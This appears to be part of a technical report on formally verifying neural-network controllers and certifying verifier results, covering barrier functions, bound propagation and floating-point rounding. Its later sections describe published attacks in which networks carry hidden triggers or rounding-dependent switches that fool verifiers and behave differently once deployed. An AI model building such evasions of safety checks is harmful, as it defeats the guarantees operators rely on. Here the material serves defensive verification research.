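Proof trees grow with the number of splits. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose to write the proof for a smaller network instead. Their certificate has two parts:

1. a proof that the smaller network satisfies the constraint
2. a proof that if the smaller network satisfies it, so does the original

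An existing tool such as Marabou can supply part 1. Part 2 uses a method that merges neurons with similar bounds, deleting them and replacing their contribution to the next layer with an interval that contains every value it could take. The smaller network then outputs a set of values that always includes the original network's output.

In the lane-keeping controller, both neurons range from 0 to 1, so a program might merge them. Merging reduces the network to the interval from −0.7 to 0.7, which is the same bridge, |u| ≤ 0.7, that was too weak in the previous section. The smaller network has a counterexample but the original does not, so the program has to restore some neurons and try again. The method gains nothing on a network with two neurons and can help only if many neurons are irrelevant to the query.

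The algorithm first searches for a sufficiently accurate small network without recording any proofs, and produces a certificate only once the answer is "unsatisfiable". The search can use any verifier, including one that cannot produce proofs. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress, and they expect shorter certificates but have not measured them. A verified checker for part 2 does not seem to exist yet.

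### Proving the verifier instead

A single proof about the verifier's code covers every answer the verifier gives. Such a proof is feasible if the verifier is simple enough, and Tobler and colleagues chose their method for its simplicity. They wrote a replacement for the faulty robustness certifier in Dafny, a language in which programmers specify what each function guarantees and an SMT solver proves that the code meets that specification.

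The program computes the largest factor by which each layer of the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. ReLU never increases a distance, so multiplying these factors gives a Lipschitz constant for the network. To certify an answer, the program checks that the winning output exceeds every other output by more than ε times the relevant constant. It computes the factors with a method that approaches them from above, using exact fractions and adding a correction whenever it rounds a number.

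On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, almost the same as the unverified program's 95.76%. Attacks showed that the share of images that are actually robust is at most 1.72 percentage points higher. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one that classifies colour photographs, but each answer then took about 8 milliseconds to certify.

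Such a constant can also help with a controller, although a product of stretching factors is often too large. For the lane-keeping network the factors are √2 and 0.7·√2, so their product is 1.4, but the network's output changes at a rate of only 0.7. The product gives a bound on the change in the next state of 1.2 + 1.4 = 2.6 times the change in x. With this bound, evaluating the controller at 25 evenly spaced states is still enough to prove that |x| ≤ 1 is inductive. Every other state is within 0.04 of one of these, so its successor differs from the computed one by at most 0.104, and no successor has |x| above 0.984. With the same spacing, a plant with six state variables would require about 244 million evaluations.

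In the Dafny proof, Tobler and colleagues took several standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The proof applies only to plain ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added in each layer). Dafny proves its claims using z3, one of the solvers in which Philipp found false "unsatisfiable" answers. A Dafny proof therefore has a larger trusted base than one checked by a small kernel.

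The theorem also assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives counterexamples to a formally verified certifier of this type for networks that run in floating point.

### Proving one part of a verifier

Large verifiers combine many components, and a proof can start with one of them. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) is about VeRAPAk, which divides a region of inputs into boxes and passes each box to another verifier. If that verifier returns "unknown", VeRAPAk divides the box further. If VeRAPAk lost a box, it could miss a counterexample and wrongly report that the region is safe.

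The dividing procedure was modelled in Dafny, with a proof that the new boxes lie inside the old one, do not overlap except at their edges, and have the same total volume as it. Together these properties mean that no part of the region is missing. The model has about 400 lines, of which 100 are the procedure and the rest support the proof. Dafny checks it in just over two minutes.

They also proved that the process ends. Distinct floating-point numbers are at least 2⁻¹⁴⁹ apart, so a box can be halved only a limited number of times. The proof does not guarantee that the process ends in a practical time, since an interval of width 2 can be halved 150 times before it reaches that limit, which allows for more than 10⁴⁵ boxes.

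The proof covers the Dafny model, not the Python program that users run. The model uses exact real numbers, takes the behaviour of the Python library's sorting function as an axiom, and assumes that the verifier handling each box is sound. To compare the program with the model, Davis and colleagues checked the proved properties on 100,000 generated test regions. They found no violations, but the tests needed a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 to allow for rounding.

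Such a test would miss a small gap between boxes. Suppose a program follows the published procedure in double-precision arithmetic and cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into ten pieces. The sixth piece ends at 0.6, but the seventh begins at 0.6000000000000001. A deployed network would never receive an input from this gap because no double-precision number lies in it, but a proof about real numbers would be incomplete because the boxes don't cover the gap.

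### Bound propagation in Lean

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN rely mainly on bound propagation, which computes guaranteed bounds for each layer from the previous layer's bounds. Each type of layer has its own rule, and the pooling bug was an error in one of these rules. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves some of these rules correct in Lean.

The simplest rules use intervals. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights. The rule for ReLU applies the function to both ends of the interval. For the lane-keeping controller, these rules again give only |u| ≤ 0.7, which doesn't capture how the action depends on the state.

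The CROWN method keeps the connection by bounding each neuron between two linear functions of the input. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.5 and at least αz, where α may be any number from 0 to 1. In the lane-keeping example, this means that g ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x and f ≥ αx, so

x' ≤ (0.85 − 0.7α)x + 0.35 + w.

With α = 0, the upper bound is 1.6, which is too loose to answer the query. With α = 1, it is 0.9, which is enough to answer the query without any splits. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α and adds parameters, called β, to account for splits. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so a checker can recompute the bound from the α it is given without trusting the search.

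TorchLean represents a network as a graph of operations and uses that graph both to run the network and to compute bounds. Its main theorem about intervals is that if every input is within its bounds, so is every value computed in the graph. The proof goes through the graph one operation at a time, using the correctness of each operation's bounding rule. An attempt to prove the faulty pooling rule correct would have failed.

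George and colleagues distinguish between theorems proved in Lean, results checked by a program written in Lean, and external software whose behaviour they assume or check afterwards. The three are easy to confuse because they appear in the same system.

| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds contain the network's values | Proved for the supported operations |
| CROWN's linear bounds | Proved for some operations |
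| Backpropagation computes the correct derivative | Proved, given a correct rule for each operation |
| Translation of a model into a graph | Proved for a restricted class of models |
| Robustness of digit classifiers | Executed: a Lean program checks the bounds |
| Controller example | Executed |
| Search for good bounds, calculations on graphics cards | Done by external software |

On 30 queries from the verifiers' competition, interval bounds in Lean established none of the properties, CROWN established six, and an external program that optimised α established 13. George and colleagues call the six results "Lean-verified", but Lean computed them with the processor's ordinary floating-point numbers, which its kernel cannot reason about. A compiled program printed "safe" but produced no theorem about the network. The proved rules make a wrong result less likely but don't rule out rounding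 errors in the computed bounds.

The controller example is even further from a safety theorem. It trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state and should decrease as the system moves. The program alternates between searching for states where it doesn't decrease and retraining. One such stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with an exact model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long.

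TorchLean also computed a guaranteed upper bound of about 0.187 on the training loss over a small box of states. If a positive loss means the Lyapunov condition fails, as is usual in this kind of training, the bound would have to be zero or less to prove the condition on that box. The published figures therefore show that the tools can process a controller, but do not prove that the controller is safe.

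## When the invariant is itself a neural network

The invariant |x| ≤ 1 is easy to write down, but a plant with several state variables may need an invariant with a complicated, curved boundary. Engineers increasingly train a second neural network to describe it. This network then becomes part of the safety proof, although training guarantees neither that the invariant is valid nor that the controller is safe.

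### Barrier functions

The second network computes a barrier function h, here with the opposite sign from before, so that h is negative on the unsafe states. For a system that moves in steps, h has to meet three conditions:

1. h(s) ≥ 0 for every initial state s.
2. h(s) < 0 for every unsafe state s.
3. If h(s) ≥ 0 and the system can move from s to s', then h(s') ≥ 0.

Let J be the set of states with h ≥ 0. J contains the initial states by condition 1, lies inside the safe region by condition 2, and cannot be left in any step by condition 3. So J is an inductive invariant, and the theorem from the Background section applies unchanged. The theorem's proof does not depend on how h is computed, so it covers a network of any size.

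For the lane-keeping controller, h(x) = 1 − |x| is a barrier function. It is also a small neural network, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The function h is at least 0.5 on the start region and negative wherever |x| > 1. From any state with |x| ≤ 1, the next state satisfies |x'| ≤ 0.9, so h(x') ≥ 0.1, the same margin as before.

Condition 3 concerns only states in J, but α,β-CROWN checks a condition on every state in a box. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite it as "h(s) < 0 or h(s') ≥ 0" and check that on a box around J. Without the first half, the check could fail because of states outside J. For example, in the box |x| ≤ 2, the state 2 is outside J and can move to 1.4, where h is negative. If J extends to the edge of the box, the verifier must also show that the next state is inside the box, because it hasn't checked any states outside the box.

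They also give a rule for disturbances. Suppose a function V, which should stay small, satisfies

V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w), with ψ(w) ≤ ν.

Then V ≤ ρ is an invariant whenever ν/κ ≤ ρ, because (1 − κ)ρ + ν ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. For the lane-keeping controller, V = |x|, ψ(w) = |w|, κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.4, so V ≤ ρ is an invariant for every ρ ≥ 0.8. The step-by-step calculation in the Background section approached the same limit of 0.8.

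### Barrier functions in continuous time

The model of a plant that moves continuously gives a velocity, ẋ = f(x), rather than a next state. Along the plant's motion, h changes at the rate ∇h(x)·f(x), where the gradient ∇h(x) lists the slope of h along each coordinate. The obvious replacement for condition 3 is to require that this rate not be negative on the boundary of J, where h(x) = 0.

That is not quite enough. If ẋ = 1 and h(x) = −x³, the boundary is x = 0, and the slope of h there is 0. The condition holds, yet the system moves from negative x, where h is positive, straight through to positive x, where h is negative. Li and colleagues avoid this with a stronger condition, as do Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*:

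∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −α·h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, for some constant α > 0.

Inside J, h may fall, but the allowed rate of fall shrinks as h approaches 0. If h starts above 0, it therefore stays at or above h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches 0. The function −x³ fails this test because it falls too fast just before the boundary.

If the lane-keeping controller updated its action continuously, a matching plant would be ẋ = 0.2x + u + w, and the closed loop would be ẋ = −0.5x + w. At x = 1, the vehicle would then move back towards the centre at a rate of at least 0.1, whatever the wind. The function 1 − |x| also passes the stronger test with α = 1, except at x = 0, where it has no derivative.

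### The learner and the verifier

Tuncali and colleagues found their quadratic function by alternating between proposing a candidate and checking it with dReal. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the same loop for neural networks. A learner trains a network on sampled states, and a verifier either proves the network valid or returns a violating state, which the learner adds to its samples.

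Suppose the learner for the lane-keeping controller can choose only c in h(x) = c − |x|. If it proposes c = 0.6, the verifier finds that the state x = 0.6 can move to x = 0.7, which is outside the proposed invariant. The learner might then propose c = 0.9. This candidate passes because from any state with |x| ≤ 0.9, the next state is within 0.85 of the centre.

The learner doesn't need to be trusted, for the same reason that a language model can safely suggest clauses to IC3. Even if it uses bad samples, a faulty training program or guesswork, the worst outcome is that the loop never finishes. The last run of the verifier must be correct, because if one of its bounds is wrong, it can accept a function that doesn't describe an invariant, and nothing later in the process would catch the mistake.

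Abate calls the result a "neural proof". It consists of a rule, which is a theorem about the conditions a certificate must satisfy, and a network that meets those conditions according to an SMT solver. No kernel has checked either the rule or the solver's answer, so this is not a proof in the proof-assistant sense. Abate also mentions a variant that drops the solver and derives a statistical guarantee from the samples. That variant scales better, but a small probability of error remains, so it is not sound by this report's definition.

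Training on counterexamples alone often produces networks that are valid but hard to verify. Li and colleagues recommend training on the verifier's bounds. α,β-CROWN computes these with ordinary matrix operations, so a training program can adjust the weights to improve them. For a drone model, α,β-CROWN verified the resulting network five times as fast as one from counterexample training. The bounds used in training don't need to be trusted either, as long as the final check is separate.

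### Branch-and-bound on the lane-keeping controller

To check a condition on a box, α,β-CROWN first looks for a counterexample by gradient descent from many starting points. If that fails, it computes bounds for the whole box. If the bounds are too loose to settle the condition, it uses branch-and-bound, splitting the box and treating each part the same way. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of parts at once. If time runs out before every part is settled, α,β-CROWN returns "unknown".

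The lane-keeping controller is small enough for us to do this by hand with plain intervals. On the box |x| ≤ 1, the intervals bound x' by 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.3, far above the required 1. Like the bridge |u| ≤ 0.7, this calculation combines x = 1 with the action for x = −1.

Halving every piece that fails leads to the same pieces as Zhou and Tripakis's method. On a piece from a to b to the right of the centre, 1.2x is at most 1.2b and the network's output is at most −0.7a:

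| Piece | Largest 1.2x | Largest action | Bound on x' with wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 0.9 | −0.35 | 0.95 |
| 3/4 to 7/8 | 1.05 | −0.525 | 0.925 |
| 7/8 to 1 | 1.2 | −0.6125 | 0.9875 |

None of the bounds exceeds 1, and the lowest, −0.75, is also acceptable. The left side mirrors the right, so eight pieces are enough in exact arithmetic.

A computer needs one more split, because the first bound is exactly 1. Binary floating point cannot represent 1.2 or 0.4 exactly, so a careful program rounds every upper bound upwards. The computed bound is then slightly above 1, and the program has to split the piece again. The bounds on the two halves are about 0.7 and 0.825, well below 1. The proof now has ten pieces, and the search has examined 19 boxes, including those it split. α,β-CROWN would need the extra split even without rounding, because its interface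 accepts only strict inequalities, so the bound would have to be below 1.

The linear bounds from the previous section make splitting unnecessary here, since with the right parameter they give 0.9 for the whole box. On harder problems, α,β-CROWN combines both techniques and must choose which variable to split. One heuristic multiplies the width of each variable's range by its coefficient in the current linear bound. With the worst parameter, that bound is 0.85x + 0.35 + w. The heuristic scores x at 0.85 · 2 = 1.7 and the wind w at 1 · 0.8 = 0.8, so it splits x. Splitting w would not help, because the plant is already linear in w.

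None of these choices affects soundness. A verifier may split any variable at any point, as long as the pieces cover the box and the bound on each piece is correct.

### Barrier functions with kinks

Continuous-time conditions involve the gradient of h, and a ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks, the points where a neuron switches on or off. Machine-learning libraries usually treat the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0. This is harmless in training but can make a safety check unsound.

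Suppose h(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x, and the plant is ẋ = 1. The boundary of J is x = 0. The library computes a slope of 0 for both neurons there, so h appears constant and the boundary condition appears to hold. But h actually falls at a rate of 1, so the system leaves J at once.

A verifier can instead allow for every slope that a neuron might have at a kink, but then it may reject correct barrier functions. Ren, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, found an exact condition. A ReLU network divides the state space into finitely many regions, and on each one h is linear, with some fixed vector of slopes a. Their theorem states that J is invariant if and only if

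a·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point x of every region that the boundary runs through or along.

A point on a kink belongs to several regions and has to pass the test for each, except regions that the boundary touches only at a corner. The theorem also assumes that J has an interior and that h is 0 only on J's boundary.

Every test at a kink has to pass, because a failed test means the system can leave the safe set from a nearby point, even if it cannot do so from the kink itself. Suppose a vehicle has to stay outside a diamond-shaped obstacle, so that h(x, y) = |x| + |y| − 1. At the right-hand corner, (1, 0), a vehicle that drives straight up moves away from the obstacle. The region above the corner has slopes (1, 1) and passes the test, but the region below has slopes (1, −1) and fails. A vehicle on the edge just below the corner that also drives up runs into the obstacle. Since velocities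 change continuously, such vehicles exist whenever the test at the corner fails.

With the new condition, a verifier can examine the regions one at a time. An earlier exact method examined every combination of regions that meet at a point, which could mean up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations for n regions.

Ren and colleagues' program locates the boundary by repeatedly halving a line between a safe and an unsafe point. It then follows the boundary from region to region, searching each one for a point where h falls. If the plant is linear, each search is a linear program. For other plants, an optimiser first looks for a violation, and if it finds none, dReal must rule one out. The program gave a definite answer for all 24 barrier networks in the experiments, 17 valid and seven invalid. The earlier method could confirm only five.

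Computation time rises steeply with the number of state variables. With two variables, a barrier network with two layers of 64 neurons took 216 seconds. With three variables, a network with two layers of 96 neurons took five and a half hours, and with six, a network with a single layer of 20 neurons took just as long.

The program is guaranteed to find every relevant region only if the boundary is connected. A ring-shaped invariant has an inner and an outer edge, and a program that follows one of them never reaches the other. If a violation were on the other edge, the program would wrongly report "safe". A soundness proof in a proof assistant would have to state the assumption that the boundary is connected, and someone would have to show that it holds for each network.

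### Bounds on gradients

Vertovec and colleagues accept some incompleteness to gain speed. They replace the exact condition with linear bounds, as α,β-CROWN does, and their method's new step is bounding the network's gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer, so the program has to bound products of numbers that are themselves known only within bounds.

The rule for this is short. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

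pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q. Similar rules give upper bounds. The program uses a linear approximation of the plant, with a guaranteed bound on its error. It divides the state space into triangles (simplices in higher dimensions) and splits the longest edge wherever the bounds are inconclusive.

Their functions are control barrier functions, which don't refer to a particular controller. The condition requires only that in every state of J some permitted action keeps h from falling too fast. A valid function therefore shows that a safe action always exists, but not that a given neural network will output one. To use the function, an engineer either adds a filter that overrides unsafe actions or checks the network's actions separately.

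The freedom to choose an action also makes the bounds easier to get wrong. Suppose an action u between −1 and 1 changes h at the rate v·u, and v is known only to lie between −1 and 1. A program that used the lower bound of v for both extreme actions would compute (−1)·(−1) = 1 for u = −1 and report a guaranteed increase in h, even though v could be 0, in which case no action helps. The correct rule pairs the negative action with the upper bound of v. The interval proofs in TorchLean rule out this kind of mistake for the operations they cover.

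On a desktop computer with an old graphics card, the program verified all six of its benchmarks. The smallest took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for dReal on the same network. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. The hardest case took 36 minutes and required about three million regions. These are tanh networks, so the times are not directly comparable with those of Ren and colleagues, but they suggest that approximate bounds with splitting scale to much larger networks than exact analysis of every region does. The number of state variables is still small; the cart-pole benchmark, for example, has four.

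In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train a controller together with a certificate that limits how much a disturbance can add to an energy-like quantity. They use counterexamples during training and verify the result with α,β-CROWN. The regions they certify are up to 78 times as large as those from a comparison method based on matrix inequalities, a standard tool in control theory. Because both the controller and the certificate are learned, the guarantee depends entirely on the final check.

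### Closed loops in the 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual friendly competition that is the broadest comparison of tools for neural-network controllers. Four tools took part in 2026, on 12 benchmarks. They compute a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach within a limited time, between 0.4 and 40 seconds for most benchmarks, rather than looking for an invariant.

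| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | unknown |
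| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but CORA verified the robustly trained one about 180 times as fast as the other. How a network was trained can evidently matter more than its size. The docking problem went unsolved for another year, although simulations look safe. Its plant is simple, but the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target, and CORA's computed set grows too large to be useful.

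All the controllers have at most a thousand neurons. The set of solved benchmarks has hardly changed since 2025, and the main progress has been in speed. JuliaReach now takes 66 seconds instead of 232 for one benchmark and 14 minutes instead of 40 for another.

Some verdicts apply to a simplified system. In a benchmark on collision warnings for pilots, the pilot may respond to each warning with one of several accelerations. The tools couldn't handle all the choices efficiently, so they analyzed two simpler versions, one where the pilot always picks the middle acceleration and one where the pilot always picks the worst. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified the first version and found a collision risk in the second. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as updating its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It found a violation in a pendulum benchmark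 that the other three tools verified. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

In another case, a benchmark on controlling the orientation of a rigid body, the report is inconsistent. The table of results lists immrax's answer as "falsified", while the text describes the benchmark as verified. A reader with a certificate could settle the matter by checking it. The organisers rerun every tool on the same hardware, which confirms that a program gives the same answer again but doesn't rule out a bug that produces the same wrong answer each time.

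### What a certificate would contain

None of the results in this section comes with a proof that a separate program can check. The barrier functions are certificates in the sense that they replace an argument about unlimited time with conditions on single states, but checking those conditions takes a full verifier, which produces no certificate for its own result.

A natural certificate for branch-and-bound would list the final pieces and the parameters of the linear bounds on each. A checker would recompute the bounds, rounding outwards, and confirm that the pieces cover the box. Much of the theory has already been machine-checked. TorchLean has proofs for several bounding rules, and Davis and colleagues proved in Dafny that a splitting procedure loses no part of a box. For continuous time, the checker would also need verified rules for gradients and the plant's approximation error.

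Such a checker would save less work than a checker for SAT proofs does. A search that halves boxes until n pieces remain has examined 2n − 1 boxes, so the final pieces are just over half of them. The checker would examine ten pieces instead of 19 for the lane-keeping controller, and at least 1.5 million regions for Vertovec and colleagues' hardest case. It would not have to search for good parameters or choose where to split, but it would still have to compute a bound for every piece, using arithmetic that has been proved sound.

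## Real numbers in the proof, finite precision in the machine

The proofs about the lane-keeping controller assume exact real numbers, but a processor rounds after almost every operation. Rounding can undermine a safety proof in two places. The verifier may round in the wrong direction while it analyzes the ideal network, and accept a false claim. Even if the verifier makes no errors, the network in the vehicle computes slightly different actions from the ideal network in the proof.

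Hardware model checking has neither problem. A SAT solver works with true and false, which need no rounding. The circuit model also gives each latch the same value, 0 or 1, that it holds on the chip.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Double precision, the usual 64-bit floating-point format, keeps 53 significant binary digits. It cannot represent 0.1 or 0.7 exactly, and it computes 0.1 + 0.7 as 0.7999999999999999. If a verifier used this result as an upper bound, the bound would be below the true value, 0.8.

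Researchers have used such tiny errors to produce false proofs. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding in the optimisation program that a complete verifier relied on, and built networks with a hidden trigger that the verifier certified as robust. The attack in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) takes unaltered test images and finds inputs within the certified distance of an image that still change the classifier's answer.

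One remedy is exact rational arithmetic, which stores each number as a fraction of two whole numbers and never rounds. The Imandra checker by Desmartin and colleagues and the Dafny program by Tobler and colleagues both use it. The drawback is that the fractions need more and more digits. Multiplying two fractions with ten-digit denominators can produce a twenty-digit denominator, and a network performs many multiplications in sequence.

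Outward rounding takes less computation than exact arithmetic. The program keeps a lower and an upper bound for every value, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If a ≤ A and b ≤ B, then a + b ≤ A + B, and rounding A + B up preserves the inequality. Similar rules cover multiplication and ReLU, so by induction over the operations the final interval contains the exact result. The intervals are slightly wider than necessary, so the verifier loses some completeness and may fail to prove some invariants that hold.

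A program can also compute quickly in ordinary floating point, then add a guaranteed bound on its error. Murray does this for the stretching factors of a network's layers. For Tobler and colleagues' colour-photograph classifier, this method cuts the calculation from many hours to 19.5 seconds, and the results agree with the exact ones to about ten digits.

Most verifiers use none of these remedies. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA among the tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. A margin of 0.1 makes it unlikely that rounding has changed a verdict, but these tools don't prove that it hasn't. If a tool produces a certificate, a checker can determine whether rounding has changed the verdict, as the Imandra checker does for Marabou's proof trees.

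### The deployed network is a different function

Exact reasoning about the ideal network does not solve the second problem. Jia and Rinard (2020) demonstrated this problem on image classifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They darkened an image until a complete verifier only just confirmed that the classification was robust. Then they made random changes of less than a millionth to a nearby image until the actual program gave a different answer. They tried five PyTorch implementations of the same layer, which round differently, so each needed its own search for a counterexample.

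Rounding can also break properties that obviously hold for real numbers. The function x/(|x| + 1), known as SoftSign, never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 15 the program returns 0.9375, but at x ≈ 15.000003 it returns about 0.93749994, because the addition in the denominator rounds up. A verifier that uses real arithmetic could therefore correctly prove that SoftSign is monotone even though the code that computes it is not.

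Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) gave the clearest account of this problem in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They distinguish two meanings of soundness for a verifier that computes bounds on a network's output:

- Theoretical soundness: the bounds contain the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic.
- Practical soundness: the bounds contain the output that the deployed program actually produces.

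Outward rounding guarantees that the verifier's bounds contain the network's exact real-number output, but not the output the controller computes in floating point, because floating-point addition depends on the order of the operations. Slides on this work from the car-parts supplier Continental (2026) give the example of adding 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision. Above 2⁵³, only even numbers are representable, so under default rounding, adding the 1s to 2⁵³ one at a time gives 2⁵³, while adding them to each other first gives 2⁵³ + 2.

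| Order of addition | Result in double precision | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2, and both intervals contain it, so both are theoretically sound. But if the verifier adds in the second order and the device in the first, the device's result, 2⁵³, lies outside the verifier's interval.

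For the same reason, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 if the processor works from left to right and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Worked from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A few neurons can compute such a sum, and the result gives information about the order or precision of the machine's arithmetic.

Szász and colleagues built networks that use this to behave well in the verifier's environment, where the proof succeeds, but give wrong answers in an environment with a different order of operations or precision. The construction provably misleads every sound verifier they knew of, including those with outward rounding, and every verifier they tested failed.

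They also argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute. Three numbers can be added in three different orders, ten numbers in more than 34 million, and one neuron may add hundreds.

The result is less alarming for a vehicle controller than for a network that runs on many kinds of computer. The controller is usually one compiled program on one type of processor, so the order of operations and the precision are fixed. A verifier that copies them and rounds outwards is practically sound, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If a ≤ A and b ≤ B, then the device's rounded a + b is at most A + B rounded up, so the interval stays valid from one operation to the next.

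Such a proof applies to only one build of the software. A new compiler version may reorder a sum or merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice, and then the verifier has to run again. The result also isn't evidence that ordinary training produces networks with hidden switches. A company that buys a trained network from a supplier it doesn't trust has more reason to worry about them.

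### How much error an invariant can absorb

The deployed controller doesn't have to match the ideal network. It only has to keep the system inside the invariant. Suppose that J is an inductive invariant of the ideal closed loop, and that the following hold for every state in J and every permitted disturbance:

1. Changing the action by some amount changes the next state by at most L times that amount.
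2. The deployed controller's action differs from the ideal network's by at most ε.
3. Every state within a distance m of the ideal next state is in J. The number m is the margin.

If m ≥ Lε, then J is also an inductive invariant of the deployed loop. At any state in J, the deployed action is within ε of the ideal one, so the deployed next state is within Lε of the ideal next state. Since Lε ≤ m, the deployed next state is also in J. The other two conditions for an invariant don't mention the controller, so they still hold, and the deployed system is safe for unlimited time.

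The argument covers a step from every state in J, so it doesn't have to track how errors accumulate across steps. After an hour, the real vehicle may be far from where the ideal controller would have taken it, but each step still starts from a state in J.

In the lane-keeping example, the next state is 1.2x + u + w, so an error in u passes through unchanged and L = 1. The margin is 0.1, so the controller's output may be off by up to 0.1 at every step. Its actual error is much smaller. The program multiplies x by a stored approximation of 0.7 and rounds the result once. For |x| ≤ 1, the approximation and rounding errors together are at most about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, 4·10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.0004 in 16-bit arithmetic.

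A verifier can establish the margin with a slightly stricter query, checking whether |x'| can exceed 1 − Lε rather than 1. For a barrier function h that changes by at most K times the distance between two states, it checks whether h(s') is always at least K·L·ε. If h is a neural network, rounding in h matters only inside the verifier, because the vehicle never runs h.

Without a margin, even the smallest error can invalidate the safety guarantee. In the earlier system x' = 2x, the controller is N(x) = x, the start states run from −1 to 0, and x must not exceed 1. The invariant x ≤ 0 has no margin because x = 0, which is on the boundary, leads back to 0.

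Now suppose that the network also adds three constants, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3, which sum to 0 in real arithmetic. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 is 0.30000000000000004, and the three constants sum to 2⁻⁵⁴, about 5.6·10⁻¹⁷. The vehicle therefore moves from x = 0 to 2⁻⁵⁴, and its distance from 0 then roughly doubles in every step. After 55 steps, which take under six seconds at ten updates per second, x is almost 2 and the system is unsafe.

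The three stored constants don't cancel, because their exact sum is 2⁻⁵⁵. A verifier that read them exactly would have detected this, so it helps to verify the weights as stored rather than the decimals in a design document. But the device's result is twice that sum, so the margin is still needed even when the verifier reads the constants correctly.

### Finding a bound on the controller's error

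The margin argument requires a guaranteed ε, which testing can't provide because the worst input may not be among those tested. *Cost of Soundness in Mixed-Precision Tuning* (Isychev and Lohar, SPLASH 2025) compares tools that choose number formats to meet an error limit. Tools that rely on test runs exceeded the limit by up to nine orders of magnitude, while those with guaranteed bounds were overly conservative, especially when the limit was tight.

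Murray derives guaranteed bounds for ReLU networks with a standard error model. Each addition or multiplication returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most a constant u, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit and 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers. (Results very close to zero need a small extra term.) If a sum takes k additions, its total error is at most

((1 + u)ᵏ − 1) × the sum of the absolute values of the terms.

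This bound holds for every order of addition. For 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 it is just over 2, and the first order in the table gives an error of exactly 2. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ it is about 4, although the exact answer is 1. The bound stays large even when large numbers cancel, so a verifier that accounts for it rejects a network with that kind of switch without having to detect the switch.

The error then travels through the network. If D is the bound on the error after one layer, the bound after the next is

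α·D + β,

where α limits how much the layer can stretch an incoming error and β covers the layer's own rounding. D starts at 0, because the network receives an input that the format can represent exactly. Murray uses the result to certify classifiers, but the same calculation would give ε for a controller.

Experiments with image classifiers indicate how much rounding matters in practice. Murray searched for counterexamples to Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier, which uses exact arithmetic and assumes the network has no rounding error. For three normally trained networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, the search found false certificates, but only for image changes of size about 4·10⁻⁸ to 2·10⁻⁶. At sizes of practical interest, such as 0.3, it found none.

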